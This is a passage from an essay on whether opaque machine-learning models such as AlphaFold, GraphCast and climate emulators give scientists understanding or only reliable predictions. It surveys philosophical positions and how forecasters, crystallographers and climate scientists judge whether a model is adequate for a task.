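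This covers much of AlphaFold's use in laboratories, but not structures that researchers never test. It rarely helps with weather forecasts, because officials have to order an evacuation before they can know whether the forecast was right, so they have to rely on the model's record.

### Sullivan on link uncertainty

A reliable forecast may not help anyone understand the weather. In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, Sullivan argues that scientists can understand a phenomenon through a model they don't understand, which many people think is impossible. She thinks the main obstacle to understanding is link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it represents.

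Her first example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which he originally ran with two kinds of coin on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, the coin moves to the nearest empty square. By the time no coin has to move, the board is segregated, even though the rule allows coins to stay where they are in a minority. The model shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences, but not why any real city is segregated. To explain that, researchers needed evidence about why people move, which they did not have until many years later. They did not need to know the details of how a computer version of the model worked.

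Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

- One network identifies melanoma in photographs of skin. Doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so Sullivan thinks the network can help them understand why a mole needs a biopsy.
- Researchers trained another, Deep Patient, on the records of about 700,000 patients and used it to predict 78 medical problems. Doctors know less about why its clues go with disease, and some may only reflect earlier doctors' decisions to order tests.
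- A third predicts whether people are gay from photographs on dating sites. Its developers took its accuracy as support for a theory about hormones before birth. But it also picked up grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, and other evidence counts against the theory.

These networks are equally opaque, so Sullivan concludes that they differ in how much understanding they can provide because the evidence linking them to the world differs.

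This comparison shows that the link matters, but it cannot rule out that opacity matters too, because all three cases are about equally opaque. Similarly, a drug trial that gave every patient the same dose could not show that the dose makes no difference.

### Whether the network contains an explanation

*Digging deeper with deep learning?* (Beisbart 2025) builds on a reply to Sullivan that Beisbart wrote earlier with Tim Räz. In that reply, Räz and Beisbart point out that Schelling's rule is short enough for people to reason about in their heads, whereas nobody can state the rule that a trained network follows. Sullivan had compared not knowing how a network works with not knowing which method a program uses to calculate factorials (the factorial of 4 is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). But anyone who knows what a factorial is can say what that program does. A network that reads handwritten digits in black-and-white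 images of 28 by 28 pixels has to handle about 10²³⁶ possible images, and nobody has a short description of its answers.

Räz and Beisbart also argue that link uncertainty and opacity are hard to separate. For example, when Zech and colleagues discovered that the network detected pneumonia partly by recognising the hospital, they learned both how it worked and how weakly its answers were connected to the disease. Räz and Beisbart accept that networks can suggest hypotheses and reveal connections within a subject, but deny that this amounts to understanding why something happens.

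Beisbart's 2025 paper works out what that would take. Suppose a scientist runs a trained network and it correctly predicts a storm. According to Beisbart, the scientist understands why the storm occurred only if five conditions hold:

- The scientist has an explanation. It must contain something such as a law, a cause or a mechanism, and leave out irrelevant information.
- The explanation is largely correct.
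- The scientist accepts it.
- The scientist has good reason to accept it.
- The scientist can use it to draw further conclusions, such as what would have happened in slightly different conditions.

To test the first condition, Beisbart rewrites a forecast as an argument: the atmosphere is in a certain state now, it changes in the way the program calculates, and so there will be a storm tomorrow. If the model is based on physics, scientists can replace the second premise with the equations of fluid motion, which also apply to many other systems. Nobody knows what to replace it with if the model is learned, since the network may contain laws or causes, or only correlations. The other conditions then fail too, because scientists cannot accept or reason with an explanation that nobody has stated.

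A biologist with a structure from AlphaFold may know that the program placed two amino acids close together because they changed together in related species. This explains the prediction but not what holds the amino acids together in the protein.

Beisbart discusses one network that does contain a law. Lemos and colleagues trained it on the observed motions of planets and moons, then searched for a formula that described the forces it calculated, and obtained Newton's law of gravity. But they had designed the network around forces between pairs of bodies and built in Newton's second and third laws of motion. Beisbart calls this "explanation in, explanation out." Vafa and colleagues trained a network on orbits without building in these assumptions, and did not obtain Newton's law from it.

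A forecaster might try to meet the condition about drawing further conclusions by running the network again from a different starting state. Beisbart replies that the ability would then belong to the person and the computer together, not to the person alone. This reply seems weak by itself, since meteorologists also need a computer to work out most consequences of the equations of motion. A more serious problem is that the network's results may be wrong. For example, learned models underestimated how much a different climate would have changed the California storm of 2017.

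Running an opaque model with different inputs can still reveal causes. Knüsel and Baumberger ran a learned climate model with and without the human influence on the atmosphere's energy balance, and it reproduced the observed warming only when they included that influence. Beisbart accepts this as a contribution to understanding. But researchers can conclude that human influence caused the warming only if they already know that the model gets the relationship right and that no other cause changed at the same time. The result also does not explain how greenhouse gases warm the Earth.

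### Jensen on mechanism uncertainty

Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, thinks Sullivan was wrong to compare neural networks with simplified models such as Schelling's. Schelling made up a rule, and its connection to real cities was uncertain until researchers looked for evidence. Developers fit a neural network to real-world measurements, so its connection to the world does not start out as a guess. Jensen argues that scientists instead lack knowledge of the causal mechanism behind the patterns the network has found, and calls this mechanism uncertainty.

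Jensen therefore regards these networks as phenomenological models, which are well grounded in data but do not show what causes the patterns. The Babylonian eclipse cycle is a much older example of such a model.

Daily checks leave little doubt that the forecasts of learned weather models match the weather, but a better score does not show how a storm develops. This is less of a problem for meteorologists than for biologists, because meteorologists already have a physical theory of storms. A forecaster can use GraphCast to predict a storm's path and physics to explain it. For most proteins, biologists have no equally detailed account of how the chain folds.

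Jensen's argument is less convincing when a model is used beyond the range of its training data. If a chemist uses a model to predict how a new kind of drug will bind to an altered protein, the evidence that the prediction matches reality is weak, so the chemist faces both the uncertainty Sullivan describes and the one Jensen describes.

### Using an idea without the computer

In *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) propose a test based only on what scientists can do afterwards, whereas Sullivan, Beisbart and Jensen discuss what a model or its user must have. Following de Regt and Dieks, they hold that scientists have gained understanding from a computer only if they can use the new idea in other situations without a full calculation. A computer might transform batteries by finding the best material for storing energy, but chemists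 would gain understanding only if they could apply the principle behind the material elsewhere.

By this test, Krenn and colleagues judged that AlphaFold is an oracle, which does not directly provide new understanding but might help people reach it later. Other computer results have passed the test. For example, researchers calculated how ammonia, NH₃, arranges itself under high pressure and unexpectedly found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. They recognised this as a familiar acid-base reaction, in which some molecules give up a hydrogen nucleus and others take it. Scientists can now apply the idea to matter under high pressure without running a simulation.

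Meteorologists know, for example, that air flows towards low pressure and that the Earth's rotation turns it, so they can sketch the winds around a storm by hand. When Hakim and Masanam tested Pangu-Weather, it turned the wind in roughly the right way. They already knew from theory what to expect, so the test gave them evidence about the network but no new idea about the atmosphere.

### Shorter calculations and simpler theories

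Lawrence and colleagues make a bolder claim for AlphaFold 2, calling it a "better-reduced" description of protein folding than the best physical theories. They take the idea of reducibility from the scientist Stephen Wolfram. A process is reducible if its outcome can be worked out without simulating every step. Lawrence and colleagues note that physics-based simulation of folding is still impractical for proteins of more than about 50 amino acids. AlphaFold 2 takes weeks to train, but then predicts a structure in seconds or minutes.

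A description can be better reduced in this sense without being truer or more informative. By this standard, the eclipse cycle is a better description of lunar eclipses than Newton's laws, because counting months takes less work than calculating orbits. GraphCast would be a better description of the atmosphere than the equations in the IFS. Lawrence and colleagues themselves distinguish a protein's structure from the process of folding, and AlphaFold's shortcut gives only the structure. They treat whether AlphaFold can help people understand folding as a separate question.

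In *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, Winsberg (2026) questions the traditional preference for simple theories. Newton could explain orbits, tides and the path of a thrown ball with three laws of motion and one of gravity. Winsberg points out that this worked because small details hardly matter at that scale, so an astronomer can predict a planet's orbit without following its atoms. A protein's shape, however, depends on hydrogen bonds, electrical forces and the surrounding water, which act at roughly the same scale and all matter at once. Winsberg concludes that no simple set of laws leads from sequence to structure. The magazine's introduction summarizes his argument as the claim that progress no longer requires simple theories.

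Winsberg's point about scale is a good reason to doubt Chen and colleagues' hope that someone will find simple laws of protein folding, as Newton did for motion. But the success of a complicated model does not rule out a simple theory. The main equations of atmospheric motion fit on a page and are more than a century old, yet learned models now forecast the weather better by most measures than models that solve those equations. Similarly, Lawrence and colleagues note that classical mechanics can describe the forces in a folding protein with a few terms, but calculating the result takes an immense amount of computation. A simple theory may therefore explain a process and still be a poor tool for predicting its outcome.

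### Whether any learned model is free of theory

Andrews (2025) argues in *The Immortal Science of ML* that no scientific use of machine learning is free of theory, although people often say that neural networks learn from data alone. Andrews's use of "theory" includes any prior knowledge or ideas about the subject. Inferring from past cases to new ones always requires assumptions that the past cases do not supply. Researchers bring in those assumptions when they define the problem, choose and prepare the data, design and train the model, and decide how to evaluate it. Andrews argues that when researchers try to ignore their assumptions and rely only on the data, they mistake quirks of the data or of their own choices for discoveries.

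GraphCast and AlphaFold both support this, since the equations of motion helped produce GraphCast's training data and known chemistry helped produce AlphaFold's.

In *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) defend a view closer to the popular one, arguing that building a learned model is mostly independent of the theory of the field where scientists use it, and that the model depends on that theory only in a weak sense. The published version, *Machine learning and theory ladenness* (2026), adds that this affects how easily methods can move from one science to another. For example, GenCast uses diffusion to forecast weather, and AlphaFold 3 uses it to predict the positions of atoms.

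These positions are easier to reconcile if most of the theory enters the models through the data and the tests. The meteorology and biology models can then have much the same network design, even though neither could exist without earlier work in its field.

Andrews's argument better supports the claim that these models give knowledge than the claim that they give understanding. It shows that their predictions depend partly on theories scientists have already tested, which makes the predictions less like an oracle's. But a forecaster who knows that the equations of motion helped produce GraphCast's training data still cannot learn from GraphCast why a particular storm formed.

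## How scientists decide whether a prediction is enough

Scientists usually have to decide whether an opaque model is good enough for a particular task before philosophers have settled whether it gives knowledge. The philosopher Wendy Parker argues that people should judge any model by whether it is good enough for the task, a position known as the adequacy-for-purpose view.

### Adequacy for purpose

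Parker starts from a 1994 warning by Naomi Oreskes and two colleagues that nobody can establish that a computer model's assumptions are true, and that good past results do not guarantee good future ones. A match with observations gives the model at most partial support. Parker thinks even this can mislead, because modellers usually know that some of a model's assumptions are false. If a good match counts in favour of the whole model, people may trust its other results without good reason. She recommends testing the narrower claim that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

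A model's purpose can include how it should reach its predictions. Scientists may want only to predict whether an event will happen, or they may also want the model to predict it for roughly the right reasons. An opaque model may be adequate only for the first purpose.

Parker separates success on one occasion from reliability. Suppose forecasters use a model to predict whether a hurricane will push the sea above a hazardous level at certain places within 48 hours. If they get one forecast right, the model was adequate on that occasion, perhaps by luck. It is adequate for this kind of forecast in general only if they are very likely to be right whenever they use it in the same way under the usual circumstances. Those circumstances include a climate like today's.

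To be adequate, a model therefore has to suit its users, their method and their circumstances as well as fit the world. A set of equations may describe a system very accurately and still explain nothing to people who can't follow them. A simplification that does no harm with one way of estimating the starting conditions may ruin the results with another. The AIFS had a problem of this kind when better starting analyses made its forecasts worse.

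Parker's main example is a model that Haasnoot and colleagues built to compare water policies for the Rhine delta up to 2100. They had five years to explore many policies with the people affected, so the model had to run quickly and be easy to understand and change. A slower, more faithful model would not have suited this purpose. They could not test the model's forecasts for 2100, so they checked whether it reproduced past water levels in important lakes, and whether changing the dikes in the model reduced flood damage by a plausible amount.

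Whether a model is adequate can also depend on how it is built. A climate model whose ocean has no currents cannot show how currents will change, however well it matches today's temperatures. In *An adequacy‐for‐purpose perspective for the environmental sciences*, Parker, Carey and colleagues add that researchers sometimes use the "best available" model for a purpose it doesn't suit, and overlook an older tool that would work.

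One objection to Parker's view is that people often cannot tell whether a model is adequate. Joel Katzav raised this about climate models and proposed using them only to find out what could really happen. Parker replies that revealing real possibilities is also a purpose, and an easier one to achieve than accurate prediction. Another objection is that she blames a good model for its users' mistakes. She answers that the model is inadequate only for that use, and that the remedy may be a better method.

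Critics also worry that the view undervalues accurate representation. Parker agrees that accurate models serve many purposes, but notes that a model can fail just as badly because it is too slow or too hard to use. This reply works well for forecasts of familiar weather but less well for what-if questions, because a model that represents the process gives people a reason to expect it to keep working when conditions change.

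Wallis (2026) discusses an example from research on microbes in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*. Wallis argues that adequacy for purpose may be a poor tool for evaluating processed data when some people produce the data and others use them. AlphaFold's database is similar, since its developers could not know what each biologist would do with the predictions. The confidence scores help, but each biologist still has to judge whether a prediction is accurate enough for the task.

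### The cost of being wrong

How reliable a model must be depends on what happens when it is wrong. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one inductive risk. Suppose that wrongly accepting a claim costs k times as much as wrongly rejecting it, and that the claim has probability p of being true. Accepting it carries an average cost of k(1 − p), and rejecting it carries an average cost of p. Accepting is the better choice only if

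p > k / (k + 1).

If wrongly accepting a prediction and wrongly rejecting it would do equal harm, a probability above 50% that it is correct is enough. If wrongly accepting it would do nine times as much harm, the probability has to exceed 90%, and if it would do 99 times as much, 99%.

Confirming higher accuracy takes many more tests. A model that is right 90% of the time has less than a 5% chance of passing 29 independent tests in a row, so 29 straight passes are good evidence that a model is right more than 90% of the time. By the same reasoning, it takes about 300 straight passes to show that a model is right more than 99% of the time.

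Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* applies this idea to explaining things with neural networks. She argues that the more harm a mistake would do, the more evidence scientists need from outside the model that its patterns hold in the world. They also need to know more about how the model works, so they can check that it produces its outputs for the reasons they think it does.

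Sullivan's high-risk example is the network that guesses sexual orientation from dating photographs. People have used theories that read character from faces to justify racism and eugenics, so wrongly accepting another one could do great harm. Researchers discovered that the network relied on grooming by using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the answer. Sullivan would not ask for the same scrutiny of a network that reads handwritten numbers.

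Richard Jeffrey answered arguments from inductive risk in the 1950s by saying that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can state a probability and let others decide what to do, as weather services do when they publish the chance of rain. But someone still has to decide whether the probability is trustworthy, and a mistake in that decision can also do harm.

Sullivan limits her argument to explaining and understanding, and suggests that some high-stakes uses may need less transparency. Hurricane forecasters can therefore use a model they don't understand without contradicting her argument. They only need to accept that the storm will probably come ashore near a certain town, and they have a record of past forecasts to support that. Lusk and Elliott (2022), in *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, argue that when scientists judge a model by its purpose, practical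 goals such as predicting landfall are a legitimate part of the assessment.

### How weather services choose

ECMWF runs learned and physics-based models side by side and does not name either as the best. Its director-general, Florian Pappenberger, writes in ECMWF's *Newsletter No. 187* (2026) that the aim is to combine their strengths, not to replace physics-based modelling. When the learned ensemble went into operation in 2025, ECMWF reported that Pappenberger called the two systems complementary and said users "decide what best suits their needs." To help them decide, ECMWF's webinar for operational forecasters, *ML for forecasters 2*, covers the learned models' known faults and how well their forecasts have matched the weather.

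The US National Hurricane Center blends the best physics-based and learned models. Its director, Michael Brennan, told Meszaros that every storm presents different challenges. His staff report errors in Google DeepMind's learned model to the company and turn the models' output into warnings about particular hazards.

A forecaster can trust a model for one purpose and ignore it for another. In 2025, the AIFS predicted the paths of hurricanes very well but not their strength. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) attributes the poor strength forecasts largely to training the model to minimise error on coarse reanalysis data, which made it predict that hurricanes would weaken too quickly. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had added the recorded strength of past hurricanes to its own model's training data. Forecasters could learn this from the training methods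 and past errors, without knowing how either network calculates a storm.

Martin and Lin (2026) interviewed 18 forecasters and meteorologists for *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology*, eight of whom also worked on AI. Several valued the speed of learned models. One forecaster looked forward to making better decisions without waiting for a physics-based run, and an air-pollution scientist thought faster forecasts could help with public warnings. But the head meteorologist at an AI weather company questioned the value of running thousands of quick forecasts when nobody knows what range of possible weather they represent. Another interviewee had seen stationary waves in humidity and pressure with no clear physical cause.

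Good calibration partly answers the concern about ensembles, because forecasters can compare an ensemble's probabilities with what happens, however those probabilities were produced. However, separate good scores for temperature and rain do not show that the two are consistent with each other in each forecast. A hydrologist needs that consistency to predict how much snow will melt into a river. Martin and Lin argue that people in fields such as water and forest management trust weather models partly because the models obey the same physical laws that those fields rely on. They found that learned models had been adopted mainly in industries such as technology and finance, which depend less on those laws.

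The World Meteorological Organization is comparing learned, physics-based and hybrid models under common rules to advise national weather services. *WP-MIP*, the project's 2026 paper, reports that learned models' ten-day forecasts are highly accurate but unrealistically smooth. It also reports that hybrids in which a learned model guides a physics-based one benefit from both. With such a hybrid, a service can use the learned model for the large-scale pattern and the physics-based model for physically consistent detail.

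### How structural biologists choose

Crystallographers can use an AlphaFold prediction without trusting it, because they can check it against their measurements. An X-ray detector records the strength of each scattered wave but not its phase (where its peaks fall), and calculating a map of the electrons in a crystal requires both. The predicted structure supplies approximate phases, and the crystallographer then adjusts the atoms to fit the measurements.

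Before starting, the crystallographer sets aside about 5% of the measurements. Comparing the finished structure with these gives a score called R-free:

R = Σ | |F_obs| − |F_calc| | / Σ |F_obs|.

Here |F_obs| is the measured strength of a wave and |F_calc| is the strength calculated from the atoms. Atoms in random positions typically give a score of about 0.59, and a good structure gives roughly 0.20 to 0.25. If the prediction was badly wrong, the score usually stays high and the crystallographer tries something else. This test doesn't depend on how AlphaFold arrived at the structure.

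The check is weaker when the measurements are poor. The phases come from the prediction at first, so the map tends to resemble the prediction even where the prediction is wrong. R-free also describes the whole structure, so it can miss an error in one small region. That is one reason Terwilliger and colleagues treat predictions as hypotheses and recommend experiments where details matter.

### How climate scientists choose

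Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 in time to use it. Climate scientists also make forecasts for several levels of greenhouse gas emissions, and at most one of those levels will occur. They have been more cautious than weather forecasters about learned models, and the models' results support that caution.

In *AI and climate modeling update* (2026), the climate scientist Gavin Schmidt reviews emulators, which are networks trained to imitate all or part of a physics-based model. Scientists use them to tune models, fill in scenarios and run larger ensembles. They can find out how far to trust an emulator by running the original model on the same case.

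However, AIMIP, a project that compares emulators of the atmosphere, has found that they work well on the short-term forecasts they were designed for but give very different and mostly unreliable results in simulations where all the oceans are warmer. According to Schmidt, this is because they learn correlations, not physics. In the training data, tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's. When the ocean suddenly warms, an emulator that has learned this pattern barely changes the air, whereas a physics-based model warms it.

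Training the network on runs of a physics-based model in which ocean temperatures change almost at random might help, because it could no longer rely on that resemblance. For now, Schmidt notes, these emulators do not respond to carbon dioxide and cannot simulate the last ice age. Hybrids that put learned components inside a physics-based model are mostly still experimental, partly because these components sometimes make the program fail or produce nonsense.

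One such hybrid shows why a component can be adequate for weather but not for climate. Pierre Gentine and colleagues started with a climate model that had a small cloud simulation in each of its roughly 8,000 grid cells. They replaced these simulations with neural networks trained on one year of the original model's output and tested on the next. The new version agreed well with the original and ran about ten times faster, but the networks did not conserve energy or moisture, and the simulated planet had no land.

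Gentine and colleagues thought the failure to conserve energy might be acceptable in a weather forecast but not in a climate prediction. If a model wrongly added one watt of heat per square metre of the Earth's surface, the atmosphere would warm by less than 0.1°C over ten days. But doubling carbon dioxide traps only about four extra watts per square metre, so in a study of that doubling, the error would be about a quarter as large as the effect itself.

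Jebeile, Lam and Räz (2020), in *Understanding Climate Change with Statistical Downscaling and Machine Learning*, use this hybrid to discuss how much people can understand with a model. They consider five things:

- whether people can anticipate how the model will behave when they change something
- how well it represents the physical processes
- how well its output matches observations
- whether the output obeys physical laws
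- whether people know where the model stops being valid

The networks made it possible to run longer simulations with a similar match to observations, but did worse in the other four respects.

Jebeile and colleagues found the same trade-off in older statistical methods. Swiss scientists adjusted regional climate forecasts using records from 85 weather stations between 1981 and 2010. This method relies on the same corrections holding in a warmer climate. It tended to exaggerate temperature changes high in the Alps, for no clear physical reason. Jebeile and colleagues conclude that neural networks partly continue earlier practice, but are especially unreliable outside their training range.

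A model with detailed physics can still be inadequate for some purposes. Several recent climate models represented physical processes in detail and did well on many tests, but predicted more warming from greenhouse gases than scientists had for decades thought likely. *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how scientists gave some of these models less weight, or none, when estimating future warming, but not when estimating some other quantities.

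### Six tasks compared

Whether a prediction is enough depends on the same four things in very different tasks: whether anyone will soon check the outcome, whether the case falls within the range of the training data, whether anyone will intervene, and how much harm a wrong prediction would do.

| Task | Checked soon? | In the training range? | Does anyone intervene? | Cost of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
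| Hurricane track | Yes, within days | Usually | People evacuate, but this does not move the storm | Lives |
| Record-heat warning | Yes, within days | Often new to the place but not to the world | Cities prepare, but this does not cool the air | Lives |
| Warming under doubled carbon dioxide | No | No | Yes, people add the gas | Decades of poor policy |
| Starting model for crystallography | Yes, against the X-ray measurements | Usually | No | Some lost work |
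| Effect of one mutation on folding | Only if someone makes the protein | The original protein usually is, the mutant often is not | Yes, someone changes the protein | A failed experiment or a wrong diagnosis |
| A drug's binding pose | Partly, and later | Depends on the drug and the protein | Yes, chemists alter the drug | Months of chemistry |

Forecasters and crystallographers can both rely on opaque models because outcomes or measurements keep testing them, although a wrong hurricane track can kill people and a wrong starting model for a protein structure rarely does more than waste time. The harm an error could do therefore doesn't by itself determine whether a task needs a mechanism. Because hurricane errors can do more harm, forecasters need a longer record of tested forecasts and a second kind of model to compare.

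For record heat, the costs also determine which forecasts are useful. Suppose it costs a city $100,000 to open cooling centres, and they would prevent $1 million of harm if record heat came. Opening them is worthwhile whenever the chance of record heat is above 10%. The city therefore needs an ensemble well calibrated at low probabilities, because a single forecast of the most likely temperature could leave it unprepared. Biegert and colleagues warn that rankings of the two kinds of model can change with the region, the period and the quantity forecast, so the city should look at results for heat in similar places.

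Warming under doubled carbon dioxide is the least suitable of the six for a learned model on its own. Scientists can't check the outcome for decades, and a good match with past weather is little evidence that a model will get the response to the gas right. They have to rely on physics, evidence from past climates and agreement between different models. An emulator can still fill in cases between runs of a physics-based model, but it will reproduce any error in that model's response to carbon dioxide.

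Predicting a protein's folded shape may not be enough to judge the effect of a mutation, because a mutation can change how much of the protein stays folded. That fraction depends on the difference in free energy between the folded and unfolded states. If the folded state is lower by 3 kilocalories per mole, less than 1% of the molecules are unfolded at room temperature. A mutation that reduces the difference to 0.5 kilocalories per mole leaves about 30% unfolded. The molecules that remain folded may look the same as before, so even a perfect prediction of their shape would miss this change. To detect it, a biologist needs a laboratory measurement or a model tested on measured changes in stability.

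A predicted binding pose can be good enough for choosing which molecules to make first, because chemists will test them. But a test that shows a drug binds does not show that it binds in the predicted position. If chemists then add a group of atoms to fill a gap in the predicted pocket, they are relying on the pose to predict the effect of that change. Co-folding models often kept placing molecules in altered pockets that could no longer hold them, so chemists have good reason to determine the structure by experiment before spending months on such changes.

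### What a field may lose by stopping at prediction

A prediction can be enough for each scientist who uses it and still leave the field worse off. Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett argued in 2024 that AI can create illusions of understanding. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) explains that researchers with these illusions think they understand a subject better than they do because AI removes the difficulties that would have exposed the gaps in their knowledge. A biologist who has struggled to determine a structure, for instance, knows which parts of it are uncertain. Messeri and Crockett also worried that researchers would mistake the questions AI can handle for all the questions worth asking.

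The largest study of research topics gives some support to that second worry. *The second half of harness design* (2026) reports that Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed about 41.3 million papers and found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI use was also associated with a 4.63% reduction in the range of topics studied and 22% less engagement between scientists, as work moved towards areas with the most data. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) also found that AI-based research is more concentrated in a few topics, and that journals retract it more often.

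These are correlations. Productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, so the difference in output does not show how much AI helped them. The fall in the range of topics is also small, and "AI" here covers many tools besides predictors such as AlphaFold. Still, if research drifted towards subjects with plentiful data, it would be harder to study proteins with no fixed shape or the stages of folding, for which there are few measurements.

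Other evidence suggests that AI can broaden research, and *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) calls the overall evidence mixed. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites studies of particular research settings in which AI directed attention to less-explored areas. It also describes a theoretical model by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills gaps between things already known. In the model, weak or moderate AI makes it easier to work in familiar areas, so scientists stay there, but they move on to newer questions once AI is capable enough. If Gans is right, the narrowing in papers published up to 2025 may not continue.

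Predictions can also free time for explanation. AlphaFold ended years of work by Lupas's team on a single protein structure, and biologists need a protein's structure before they can explain how it works. A laboratory could instead use the time saved to collect more structures. In climate science, some of the benefit is going directly to physics-based models. Schmidt describes how researchers recently used AI agents to translate a full ocean model into a modern programming framework without compromising its physics. The new version runs on graphics chips and can automatically calculate how changing an input would affect its results.
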